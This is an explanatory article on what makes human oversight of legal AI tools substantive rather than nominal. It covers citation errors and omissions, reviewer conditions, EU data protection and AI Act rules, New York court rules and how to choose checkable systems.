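# Substantive human oversight of AI legal work

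## What legal AI produces and what overseeing it involves

Legal AI is software that uses machine learning to do reading and writing work for lawyers and judges, such as finding the law on a question, summarising documents, reviewing contracts, drafting court filings and predicting how a case will end. Legal AI output is any text or score from an AI system that states, applies or predicts law. Most of these systems now use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. Some are general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others, such as CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters and Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, connect a language model to a publisher's collection of statutes and court decisions.

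Human oversight of legal AI means that a person examines the output, with the power to reject or change it, before anyone acts on it. Almost every rule on legal AI relies on that person. In 2026 New York's court system adopted a model rule that individual judges may apply. It allows lawyers and parties to use AI but requires them to "carefully review" what they file and to check for themselves that it contains no fictitious cases or statutes. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examined New York's rules and guidance on AI and found the same sequence throughout: understand the tool, verify its output, then review and certify before filing. The documents leave open how to carry out these steps.

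Researchers have no shared definition of human oversight either, and the roles in it remain unclear, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology and law. In legal work, the most important distinction is between substantive and nominal oversight. Substantive oversight is review by a person who has the knowledge, information, time and authority to reject or change the output, and who uses them. Nominal oversight exists on paper but could not, or in practice does not, change anything. Datoo, a council member of the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, compares a lawyer who provides only nominal oversight to a fuse, which directs nothing and absorbs the failure when the system is under strain.

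### How many lawyers and judges use it

Williams cites industry surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI (systems that produce new text or images) rose from 14% to 26% in 2025, and organisation-wide use reached roughly 40% in 2026, though the two surveys may not have asked the same question. Legal aid offices seem to have adopted AI faster. In Illinois, 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no AI use in 2024, and a year later 74% reported using it. In a sample of 1,600 US federal civil complaints, text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026, though any detector errors would affect these figures.

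*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley and Linna, 2026) reports a random-sample survey of US federal judges. The researchers approached 502 judges in late 2025 and 112 replied, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used such tools weekly or daily. About 38% had never used any. The most common use was legal research (30%), followed by document review (15.5%), according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). With 112 replies, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence that many federal judges have tried AI than of the exact share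 who have.

### From a question to an answer with citations

In a hypothetical case, a tenant in an American state moved out forty days ago, and the landlord has not returned the deposit. The tenant's lawyer asks a research tool whether the client can recover twice the deposit.

The tool first searches its collection for passages similar to the question. It either looks for shared words or converts the question and passages into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts concern similar things. The search returns the closest matches, which are often single paragraphs rather than whole decisions. The tool then combines these passages with the question and the vendor's standing instructions, and gives the language model the result as one long text.

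The model continues that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how much weight to give each earlier token and, from that, which token is likely to come next. Either the model writes citations as part of its text, or the software adds them by linking a sentence to one of the retrieved passages. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation.

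Retrieval gives the model real law to work from, but it doesn't change how the model generates text. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a generative system predicts plausible text and is not a database of verified authorities (statutes, decisions and other sources of law that a court may or must follow). A link beside a sentence shows where a passage came from, but not whether the passage supports the sentence. In tests that predate today's models, commercial legal research tools still gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries.

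The search also has a weakness, because it ranks cases by their resemblance to the query. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, point out that a case can closely match a query's wording but be legally irrelevant because a later decision overruled or limited it. To catch this, a system needs data that the matching words do not supply, such as the case's date, court and later history.

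### Four ways the answer can be wrong

The answer to the deposit question cites an **invented case**, *Harlow v. Dunmore Lettings*, with a volume number, a page and a quotation. The model produced text that looks like a citation, but no court ever decided such a case. Retrieval makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because the model can still write a case name that appeared in none of the retrieved passages. One public database lists more than 2,200 incidents in which lawyers or parties filed invented citations.

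A **misgrounded citation** points to a real source that does not support the claim. For example, an answer cites a real decision for the rule that tenants recover double, but the decision concerns whether a landlord must itemise deductions. A hurried reader can easily miss the error because the link works and the decision is on the right subject.

Legal AI can apply an outdated rule. For example, if the legislature cut a landlord's time to return a deposit from 45 days to 30 last year, the AI's search might return a passage quoting the old statute because its wording closely matches the question. The AI would then wrongly answer that the landlord still has time on day 40.

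**A missing authority.** The answer omits a decision from two months ago, in which the state's highest court held that a tenant who leaves no forwarding address cannot recover double. This client left none. The cases the answer does cite are all real, current and fairly described. Perhaps the collection did not yet include the new decision, or the search ranked it too low. Alex Smith, a product director at the legal software company iManage, warns in the Law Gazette that AI models may miss relevant case law because they depend on data that someone has indexed and published.

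Williams sorts such failures into two kinds. The invented case, the misgrounded citation and the outdated rule are errors of commission. They appear in the output, so a reader can check them against the record. The missing decision is an error of omission. The text reads exactly as it would if the decision did not exist, so checking every citation will not reveal the error.

Williams concludes from this that only redoing the research can reveal an omission, and that reviewing the output cannot meet the duty "even in principle". That is right for a reader who has only the output, but it seems too strong for one who brings outside knowledge. In an example from the same paper, a New York judge named filings that ignore controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division as a major problem with AI-generated work. A judge who already knows those decisions can see that they are missing. A lawyer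 can also use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a given case, to see what became of the cases the answer mentions. This takes less work than fresh research, but it finds only omissions connected to something in the answer.

The problem was milder with older legal software. In technology-assisted review, software sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant, and lawyers can sample those marked irrelevant to estimate how many relevant documents it missed. They can't check an AI-written memo this way because there is no comparable set of excluded documents to sample.

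Restrepo and colleagues add a theory about when a model starts fabricating. In their simulated court brief, six steps of correct legal analysis are followed by a fabricated case, so a lawyer who checked only the opening would gain confidence just before the error. The simulation uses values the researchers assigned and a single attention head, one of the many components that weigh earlier tokens in a real model. It illustrates how this error could happen but does not measure any product's behavior. Even without the theory, accurate early pages are weak evidence that later pages are accurate.

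### The people around an output

Koenecke and colleagues classify legal AI by who uses it and for what. They distinguish tasks, such as finding or summarising material, from judgments, such as deciding who is liable. The same error has different consequences for different people.

A practising lawyer signs the filing and answers for it to the court and the client. The lawyer has the training to check the output, but Koenecke and colleagues list over-reliance and the gradual loss of skill as risks. In-house teams, the lawyers a company employs, use similar tools for contracts and internal advice. Much of that work never reaches a judge or an opponent, so the team's own review may be the only one. In a 2026 survey that Williams cites, 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working.

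A judge's position is different because what a judge writes can bind other people. Guidance from an advisory committee of the New York courts lets judges delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment.

Oversight is hardest for people without a lawyer. Where a New York judge adopts the model rule, people who represent themselves must review and certify AI-assisted documents just as attorneys must, but without the training to assess them. For many of them, AI is the only help available, since low-income Americans get insufficient help, or none, for 92% of their civil legal problems.

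The client and the opponent usually do not operate the tool. The client bears the loss when advice is wrong, but may never see the AI output it was based on. The opponent has a motive to check every citation, and opposing counsel did challenge the invented ones in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made such citations notorious. But an opponent has much less reason to point out a helpful argument that the other side missed.

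### Reviewing, verifying, explaining, contesting

"Checking" can refer to four different activities. Reviewing means reading the output as a whole and judging whether it answers the question, reasons soundly and fits the client's facts. Verification is narrower and means checking a claim against a source independent of the system that produced it, such as the statute on the legislature's own site. Asking the chatbot whether its case is real does not count. A lawyer could review the deposit memo carefully, find it persuasive, and still miss the change from 45 days to 30 because they didn't check the current text. Datoo draws the same distinction from the court cases on fabricated citations, concluding that the duty is to verify and that supervising is not enough.

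Explaining an AI system's conclusion can mean justifying it, which is giving the legal reasons that support it, whatever process produced it. It can also mean giving a faithful explanation, which describes the reasoning that actually determined the system's output. The lawyer in the deposit case can justify the claim for double recovery from the statute and the decisions without knowing why the model put one case before another.

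Contestation is an outside challenge to a conclusion, made by someone it affects to a person who can change it. Law360's *Duty to give AI reasons* argues that nobody can properly contest a decision that nobody can explain. This is most true of a bare score, which gives the affected person nothing to answer. It is less true of a written argument, because the landlord's lawyer can rebut a citation to an invented case by showing that the case does not exist, without knowing anything about language models.

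### Dividing the duties

The tool and the workplace limit what a reviewer can do, so oversight duties have to begin before the review. One way to divide these duties is by stage: transparency in design, responsibility in deployment, and explainability in use.

The provider, the organisation that builds the system, is responsible for transparency in design. For a legal research tool, this would include disclosing which collection the tool searches, how recent that collection is, which passages the tool retrieved for a given answer, and how it performed in tests. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in Communications of the ACM, sets a higher standard, under which a system's logic should be intelligible to the decision-makers it advises and the people it affects, and open to independent testing. Nobody can yet fully explain a large language model's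 logic in this way, so the visible sources and test results matter even more.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, is responsible for its deployment. It determines who answers for the use, and whether that person has the skill and time to do so. JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform charity, would place a duty to act responsibly on everyone involved in deploying AI in the justice system. This broad duty is sensible, but each matter still needs a named person who holds it.

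The practitioner is responsible for explainability when legal AI is used. The tenant's lawyer should be able to tell the client or the court which rule supports the claim, where that rule comes from, and what a human checked. This is mainly a duty to justify the claim, and it does not require the lawyer to describe the model's internal calculations.

Existing laws and professional guidance take a similar approach. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the European Union's AI Act will require these systems to be designed so that deployers can "interpret a system's output", as *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) notes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act requires providers to build systems that people can effectively oversee, and deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. In the United States, the American Bar Association's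 *Resolution 604* calls for human oversight and for traceability across design, deployment and use, and rejects shifting legal responsibility to an algorithm.

But the stages depend on one another. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the legal duty to explain often falls on an organisation that lacks the technical records it needs to do so. If the vendor keeps no record of the retrieved passages, the lawyer cannot reconstruct why the 45-day rule appeared.

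The computer scientist Virginia Dignum offers accountability, responsibility and transparency as an older and better-known set of principles for responsible AI. Her principle of transparency concerns the ability to describe, inspect and reproduce how a system reaches its decisions, including the data behind them, and it corresponds closely to transparency in design. Her principle of responsibility covers everyone who builds, sells or uses a system, whereas responsibility in deployment concerns the organisation that chose to use it. The larger difference is in accountability, which for Dignum includes explaining decisions to the people they concern, as explainability in use does, and also justifying those decisions to them.

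Academics usually understand accountability to also require someone entitled to demand the explanation and act on it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) summarizes an existing account of accountability in phases. One party gives information about its conduct, and the other questions and debates it, then reaches a judgment, which may bring sanctions. Remedies such as correction or compensation can follow. The division by stages covers the information but little of the debate or the judgment. A firm could satisfy all of it and still give the tenant no way to have a wrong answer corrected, so contestation needs separate treatment alongside the three duties.

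## What makes human oversight real

Human oversight of legal AI is substantive when the reviewer understands the system's limits, sees the material behind the output, has enough time, can reject the output without penalty, and forms their own judgment. Writers on legal AI broadly agree on most of these conditions. Datoo thinks the lawyer's role becomes symbolic without understanding, time, authority and the means to question the output. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq gives nearly the same conditions. The need for independent judgment gets less attention, although a reviewer can meet every other condition and still simply accept the output.

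### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer who doesn't know how a tool fails will check for the wrong errors. A lawyer who has heard only about invented cases will confirm that every case in the deposit memo exists, then sign a memo that misses the high court's new decision. Reviewers also need to know how the tool fails on the particular task. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. Her success with the summaries is a poor guide to how well the tool will draft arguments, and she may not notice that the task has changed.

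In a survey that Williams cites, most law firm respondents had received no training in generative AI. Even a training certificate would be weak evidence that a reviewer understands the tool. A better sign is whether the reviewer can say, before opening the output, which errors the tool tends to make on this kind of task and how to find them. Often nobody can answer this well, because data on error rates for specific legal tasks is scarce. According to Williams, a New York State Bar Association committee questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" could work, but still told lawyers to vet tools for reliability.

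The material behind an output includes the question someone gave the tool, the passages it retrieved, the date of the collection it searched and the client's own documents. Suppose a supervising lawyer at the tenant's firm sees only a finished letter demanding double the deposit. The letter is fluent and the statute is real, but the client's email about leaving no forwarding address is in a file the supervisor hasn't opened. The supervisor can then judge only whether the letter is plausible, and a language model's text usually is. An auditor can check whether the review screen displays the sources. System logs may also show whether anyone opened them, but not whether anyone read them.

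Time is the easiest condition to measure. The Mondaq article gives the example of a reviewer who has to clear several hundred items in a day. At 300 items in eight hours, each gets 96 seconds, which is enough to spot a missing signature but not to read a court decision. Review time is most useful when compared with the number of authorities in the document. A lawyer new to the case who approves a brief with twelve citations after four minutes has not checked those citations.

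The review also has to happen early enough to prevent mistakes. A lawyer who reads a letter after the software has sent it can only correct them. This matters more with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. As the Mondaq article notes, a person who approved the goal at the start may never have approved the sources the agent consulted or the messages it sent.

A junior lawyer may have a formal right to reject an AI draft but be reluctant to exercise it, because rejection could mean redoing the work in hours the firm can't bill or telling a partner that the expensive new tool saved no time. Doubtful passages then get through. The best evidence that reviewers have real authority is a record of past rejections and what happened to the people who made them. A reviewer who has approved 500 outputs in a row may have no practical power to refuse. But Williams points out that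 a high acceptance rate can reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer, so the rate means little without knowing how many of the accepted outputs were wrong.

A reviewer with all of this can still fail to form an independent judgment. This usually happens when the reviewer starts from the output and looks for errors, because their questions then come from the output. The deposit memo discusses whether the landlord missed the deadline, so the reviewer thinks about the deadline and never asks about the forwarding address. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down the main issues and a provisional answer before reading the memo. Others can inspect that note, as well as substantive corrections and reasons that don't just repeat the memo. But a lawyer who works out every answer from scratch saves little by using the tool.

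### Stated controls, operating controls and evidence

Most organisations describe their oversight in a policy, but a policy can be accurate without having much effect. The Mondaq article distinguishes three things people call a "control". The stated control is the rule in the policy, for example that a human must review AI-generated work. The operating control is whatever makes the review happen in daily work, such as a filing system that won't release a document until a named lawyer has checked it. Evidence of operation is the record that the control worked in a particular case or over a period. Auditors have long used a similar distinction.

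Williams discusses *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. Williams attributes this to the policy, which didn't specify how much verification the tool and task needed. That may be part of the explanation, but invented citations are the easiest errors to find, and looking up each one would have been enough. The firm seems to have had no mechanism for enforcing its policy, such as a block on filing until someone had opened every cited case.

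The Mondaq article recommends tracing each control through eight elements: its trigger, the person responsible, the information and authority that person has, the timing, the evidence, the response to a problem, and feedback. At the tenant's firm, the trigger could be any outgoing document that cites law. A named lawyer would review it with the retrieved passages and the client's file open, and the document system would hold the document until the lawyer had recorded a result for each legal authority cited. If the lawyer found the outdated 45-day rule, someone would search the firm's other recent deposit letters for the same mistake.

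An approval record with only a name and a time shows just that someone clicked a button. It is more useful if it also shows what the reviewer looked at, what they changed and why they accepted a doubtful point. The article sensibly says that the record should be proportionate to the risk, so an ordinary AI-assisted email does not need one, and warns that a heavily documented process can still be ineffective.

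### Token involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result and then claiming that a human decided.

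Under guidance that EU data protection regulators finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. An employee who routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on them does not count as human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance sets no explicit requirement for review time.

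In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payments. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency for details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left unprotected, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would deny having made a decision.

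A legal aid office could face the same problem if it bought a tool that scores applicants on their chance of winning, and its caseworkers turned away nearly everyone who scored below 40. Under *SCHUFA*, the score could well count as the decision, even if a caseworker signed every refusal. The judgment does not specify how strongly someone must rely on a score for this to apply. Article 22 matters much less for research memos and draft letters, which don't usually decide anything about a person by themselves.

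The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into statute. It replaces Article 22 in UK law and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Act also relaxes the restrictions on solely automated decisions. Organisations may generally make significant automated decisions that do not use especially sensitive data, such as health data, if they provide safeguards, including human intervention and a way to contest the result. A finding that human involvement was nominal will therefore often trigger those safeguards without making the decision unlawful.

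### The abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Its requirement of effective oversight applies to high-risk systems, a category it defines largely by use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
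- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

A person's presence alone does not satisfy this list, which Bauer (2026) calls a capability standard in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. He reports that, similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. Bauer runs a compliance firm and his paper is mainly an economic model, but this reading fits the text of the Act. He also argues that a regulator can't directly observe the ability to override, but can observe that a deployer assigned and trained someone, which he considers a poor proxy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*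 (2025) similarly describes setting clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem.

Records of overrides and review times would help here because they show what reviewers did, but a regulator would also need to know whether the reviewers overrode the right outputs.

Awareness of automation bias seems the weakest requirement on the list, because a reviewer who knows about the bias can still have just 96 seconds per item. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the provider must enable awareness, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace and has individual and organisational causes that the provider does not control. It also reports that the European Parliament warned, during the law's development, that keeping a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the final Act do not contain the explicit warning about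 automation bias.

Article 14 does not expressly require that reviewers have enough time or that they can object without penalty. Article 26 helps somewhat because, as Bauer notes, it requires deployers to give overseers sufficient authority and training. Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent judgments in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

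### Which legal uses are high-risk, and from when

Among legal tools, the high-risk category mainly covers those used by courts. *Recital 61*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes systems used by "a judicial authority" or on its behalf to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a particular case. The category also includes tools for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The recital adds that AI may support a judge's decision but not replace it.

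The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how the classification works:

| Treatment under the Act | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Drafting the reasoning of a judgment; selecting precedents by analysing the facts of a case; suggesting text for decisions in repetitive cases |
| Within the category but exempt | Natural-language search of a public case-law database; proofreading a judgment; checking a judge's finished draft for factual questions it missed |
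| Outside the category | Transcribing hearings; answering visitors' questions about procedure on a court website; assigning cases by workload |

The distinction between search and analysis is subtle. A tool that finds family maintenance cases by keyword is a search engine, but one that reads the facts of a dispute and suggests which precedents apply is high-risk, because it helps apply the law to those facts.

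Most law-firm tools fall outside the high-risk category because a law firm is not a judicial authority. The tenant's lawyer could therefore use a research system without triggering Article 14, while a system that did the same work for the judge in the case would be high-risk. A lawyer who sits as an arbitrator may also need a system that meets the high-risk requirements. It is less clear whether the category covers a general chatbot when a judge pastes the facts of a case into it, because the category depends on a system's intended use.

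None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply to the courts' tools from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems covered by EU product safety law from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

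The Omnibus also softened a duty that does apply to law firms. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now requires them to take measures to support its development. Bauer thinks that until late 2027 contracts will determine whether the human behind an AI system is a real safeguard, if anything does. That overstates the role of contracts for lawyers, because courts already sanction them for citing invented cases in filings, regardless of their contracts.

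### What a signature certifies in New York

The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the state's court rules, which took effect on 1 June 2026. Under its statewide policy, courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers, or require them to disclose that use. The order's reason is that filers' existing duties apply whichever tools they use. In courts that adopt the model rule, a signature certifies that the signer did the required review and that the paper contains no fabricated or fictitious content. A court can impose sanctions if either is untrue.

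An opponent or judge can check within minutes whether a cited case exists, but has almost no way to check how carefully the signer reviewed the filing, especially without knowing that AI helped write it. In practice, the rule is therefore much stricter about fabrication than about the quality of review. An outdated rule or a missing authority is probably not "fabricated or fictitious", although older rules on frivolous arguments and professional conduct may still apply. Williams argues more broadly that certifying a filing means accepting personal responsibility for it, but the certification does not show that relying on the tool was appropriate.

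New York is more restrictive with its own judges and court staff. According to Williams, the court system's internal policy describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research. The court system's technology division also approves individual products for staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe. So a judge still has to decide whether it suits the task.

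### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system that would otherwise look too flawed because a human is supposed to catch its errors. When the system fails, the agency and vendor can blame that person.

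Green wants institutions to take on the oversight that these policies assign to individual reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it through a democratic process.

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a similar "oversight fallacy". By the time an official reviews an output, the designers have already chosen the system's data and objectives, and the official may not be able to see those choices. The paper's main illustration is a hypothetical city management platform, so it shows how the problem could arise rather than how often it does. Likewise, in legal work, a vendor decides which courts' decisions to include in a research tool and how to rank them, and the lawyer who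 reads the resulting memo may never learn of those choices.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that its oversight rule is only one of several safeguards. Article 14 is aimed in particular at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality and accuracy. This is a good answer for the courts' tools once those duties apply, but not for most law-firm tools, which the high-risk requirements don't cover. Human review is often the main safeguard for those tools, so Green's objection is stronger for them.

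Some legal output is also much easier to check than the predictions in many government systems. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists and read what it decided, whereas a caseworker has no way to check whether a particular person will commit a crime next year. Green's pessimism therefore seems least justified for invented and misgrounded citations. It is more convincing for omitted authorities and for scores that predict how a case will end.

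Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, proposed in a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust" that overseers should be treated as fallible too and subjected to checks, such as collective decisions and limited terms. He accepts much of Green's diagnosis. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a legislature should require oversight before anyone has shown that it works. Without the requirement, a person harmed by a wrong output might find nobody with the power to correct it. A sensible compromise is to keep the reviewer but not count the review as a safeguard until the organisation has evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

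### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have also asked what it takes for a human to control an automated system. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and its possible effects, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

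The tracking condition suggests a practical test for a legal research tool: would its answer change the day after the state's highest court overruled the main case in the deposit memo? A tool that ranks cases only by similar wording would fail because its answer would stay the same. A reviewer can make up for this by checking the case's later history, but the control then comes from the reviewer and is lost when the reviewer is too rushed to check.

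The tracing condition requires more than a signature. A partner who signs an AI-drafted brief without understanding the tool is legally answerable for it, but the condition isn't met unless someone else in the chain understands the tool. Such a partner is an example of Datoo's "fuse". English law has moved in a similar direction on delegated litigation work. In *Mazur*, the Court of Appeal required an authorised lawyer to genuinely direct and supervise that work.

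A well-designed tool could satisfy the two conditions with only occasional human checks, and a signature on every page would not guarantee that a poor tool met them. It is difficult to decide whose reasons the system should track. The tenant wants to win, but in many American states the tenant's lawyer must tell the court about directly adverse controlling authority that the other side has not disclosed. A tool that left out the decision on forwarding addresses might serve the client's immediate wishes while putting the lawyer in breach of that duty.

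## Choosing a system whose output can be checked

A legal AI system is checkable if a reviewer can trace its statements to their sources, see what it searched, and later reconstruct how it produced an answer. A law firm can test for these properties before buying a tool, and a court can do so before approving one for its judges. Vendors' own descriptions are not enough, since Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that providers' promises of "hallucination-free" citations were overstated.

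*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) suggests turning the demands of legal reasoning into testable design obligations. One such demand is to apply the law that was in force when the events happened, as a court normally does. A buyer could test this by asking a tool the deposit question twice, for a tenant who left before the legislature cut the landlord's deadline from 45 days to 30 and for one who left afterwards. The tool fails the test if it gives the same number of days for both tenants.

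### What the system should show and record

A link should open the exact passage that supports a sentence, not the first page of a forty-page decision, so that the reviewer can compare the two in seconds. But a passage may match the sentence and still be the wrong authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its source supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings. A good display therefore shows the court, the date and any later history beside the passage. A buyer can test a system by taking twenty linked sentences from sample answers and counting how many of the passages support them.

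Omissions are harder to display. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a design for summaries of depositions, which are records of sworn testimony taken before trial. The design shows the reviewer both unsupported claims and omissions. This is feasible because software can compare the summary with the whole deposition. Legal research has no single, complete text to compare against, so the nearest substitute is to disclose what the tool searched.

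That disclosure should appear with each answer and name the databases and the latest date they cover. If the deposit memo stated that the tool's collection of high court decisions ended three months ago, the lawyer would know to look for newer ones. A firm's internal model can also direct lawyers to other sources. Joanna Goodman reports in the Law Gazette that the model at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard has no connection to LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. A lawyer who asks it a legal question gets a reply that it lacks access to that information, along with a referral to the firm's research page. A simple test of any research tool is to ask about a decision published last week.

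The system should also record which version of the model produced each answer, because a newer version can be worse. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. Around 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures are lower bounds because the study counted only cases that did not exist or whose names did not match the reference. Williams adds that performance can shift even when a model's name stays the same. A buyer can ask for notice of every model change and rerun a fixed set of test questions each time.

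A log lets someone reconstruct an answer after a problem emerges. It should contain:

- the user's prompts and the vendor's standing instructions
- the model version, and the settings that affect its output
- each search, with the documents it returned and their dates
- the intermediate steps, such as which pages the tool opened
- the output as the tool delivered it, before anyone edited it

*SerenAI* (Babayev, Sinitsa and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a company that wants to sell legal AI, proposes adding a digital fingerprint of the exact model and the version of any automatic checker. The system has not yet been validated for legal work, but the suggestion is sensible and easy to adopt. The record of searches and opened pages is especially valuable because the software logs them as they happen, whereas the reasoning a model displays may not reflect what determined its answer.

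In *Cork v Smith*, a 2026 English insolvency case, the law firm Pinsent Masons had presented inaccurate material generated by an AI tool it was piloting. According to Goodman, the judge could read the chat transcript and see that the tool had repeatedly reminded its user to check citations against authoritative sources. Without the transcript, the firm could more easily have blamed the software. Williams reports that New York's court system already keeps the prompts of its judges and staff as institutional records open to audit. Chat logs often contain confidential client information, so a buyer also has to settle where the vendor stores them and for how long.

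A complete log can still be unreadable. In one test, AI agents made between 19 and 174 calls to their search and reading tools on a single research question. A lawyer must be able to filter such a log, for example to see only the documents that the tool opened but did not cite. Before buying, the firm can choose an answer from a month-old trial and ask the vendor to reconstruct it.

### Measured error rates

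Last, a buyer should ask for an error rate for each task and a description of how it was measured. Early studies found high rates. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, tested general-purpose models on questions about federal court cases. Williams reports that 58–82% of the answers were wrong, while *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, the weakest model. The models had to answer from memory and are now obsolete.

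The 17–33% range for commercial legal research tools comes from Magesh and colleagues, who ran the first preregistered test of such products, with the method fixed in advance. The range counts misgrounded citations as well as false statements. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) summarises the results by product. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of queries and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database was accurate on 49% and hallucinated on 43%. The remaining answers were incomplete or were refusals. Westlaw's tool hallucinated less often than GPT-4 but was also accurate less often.

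In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a control group of lawyers. The AI products were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Accuracy made up half of the overall score, source quality 40% and presentation 10%. But Legal Technology's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the leading products were missing. The legal research company vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test did not suit enterprise tools.

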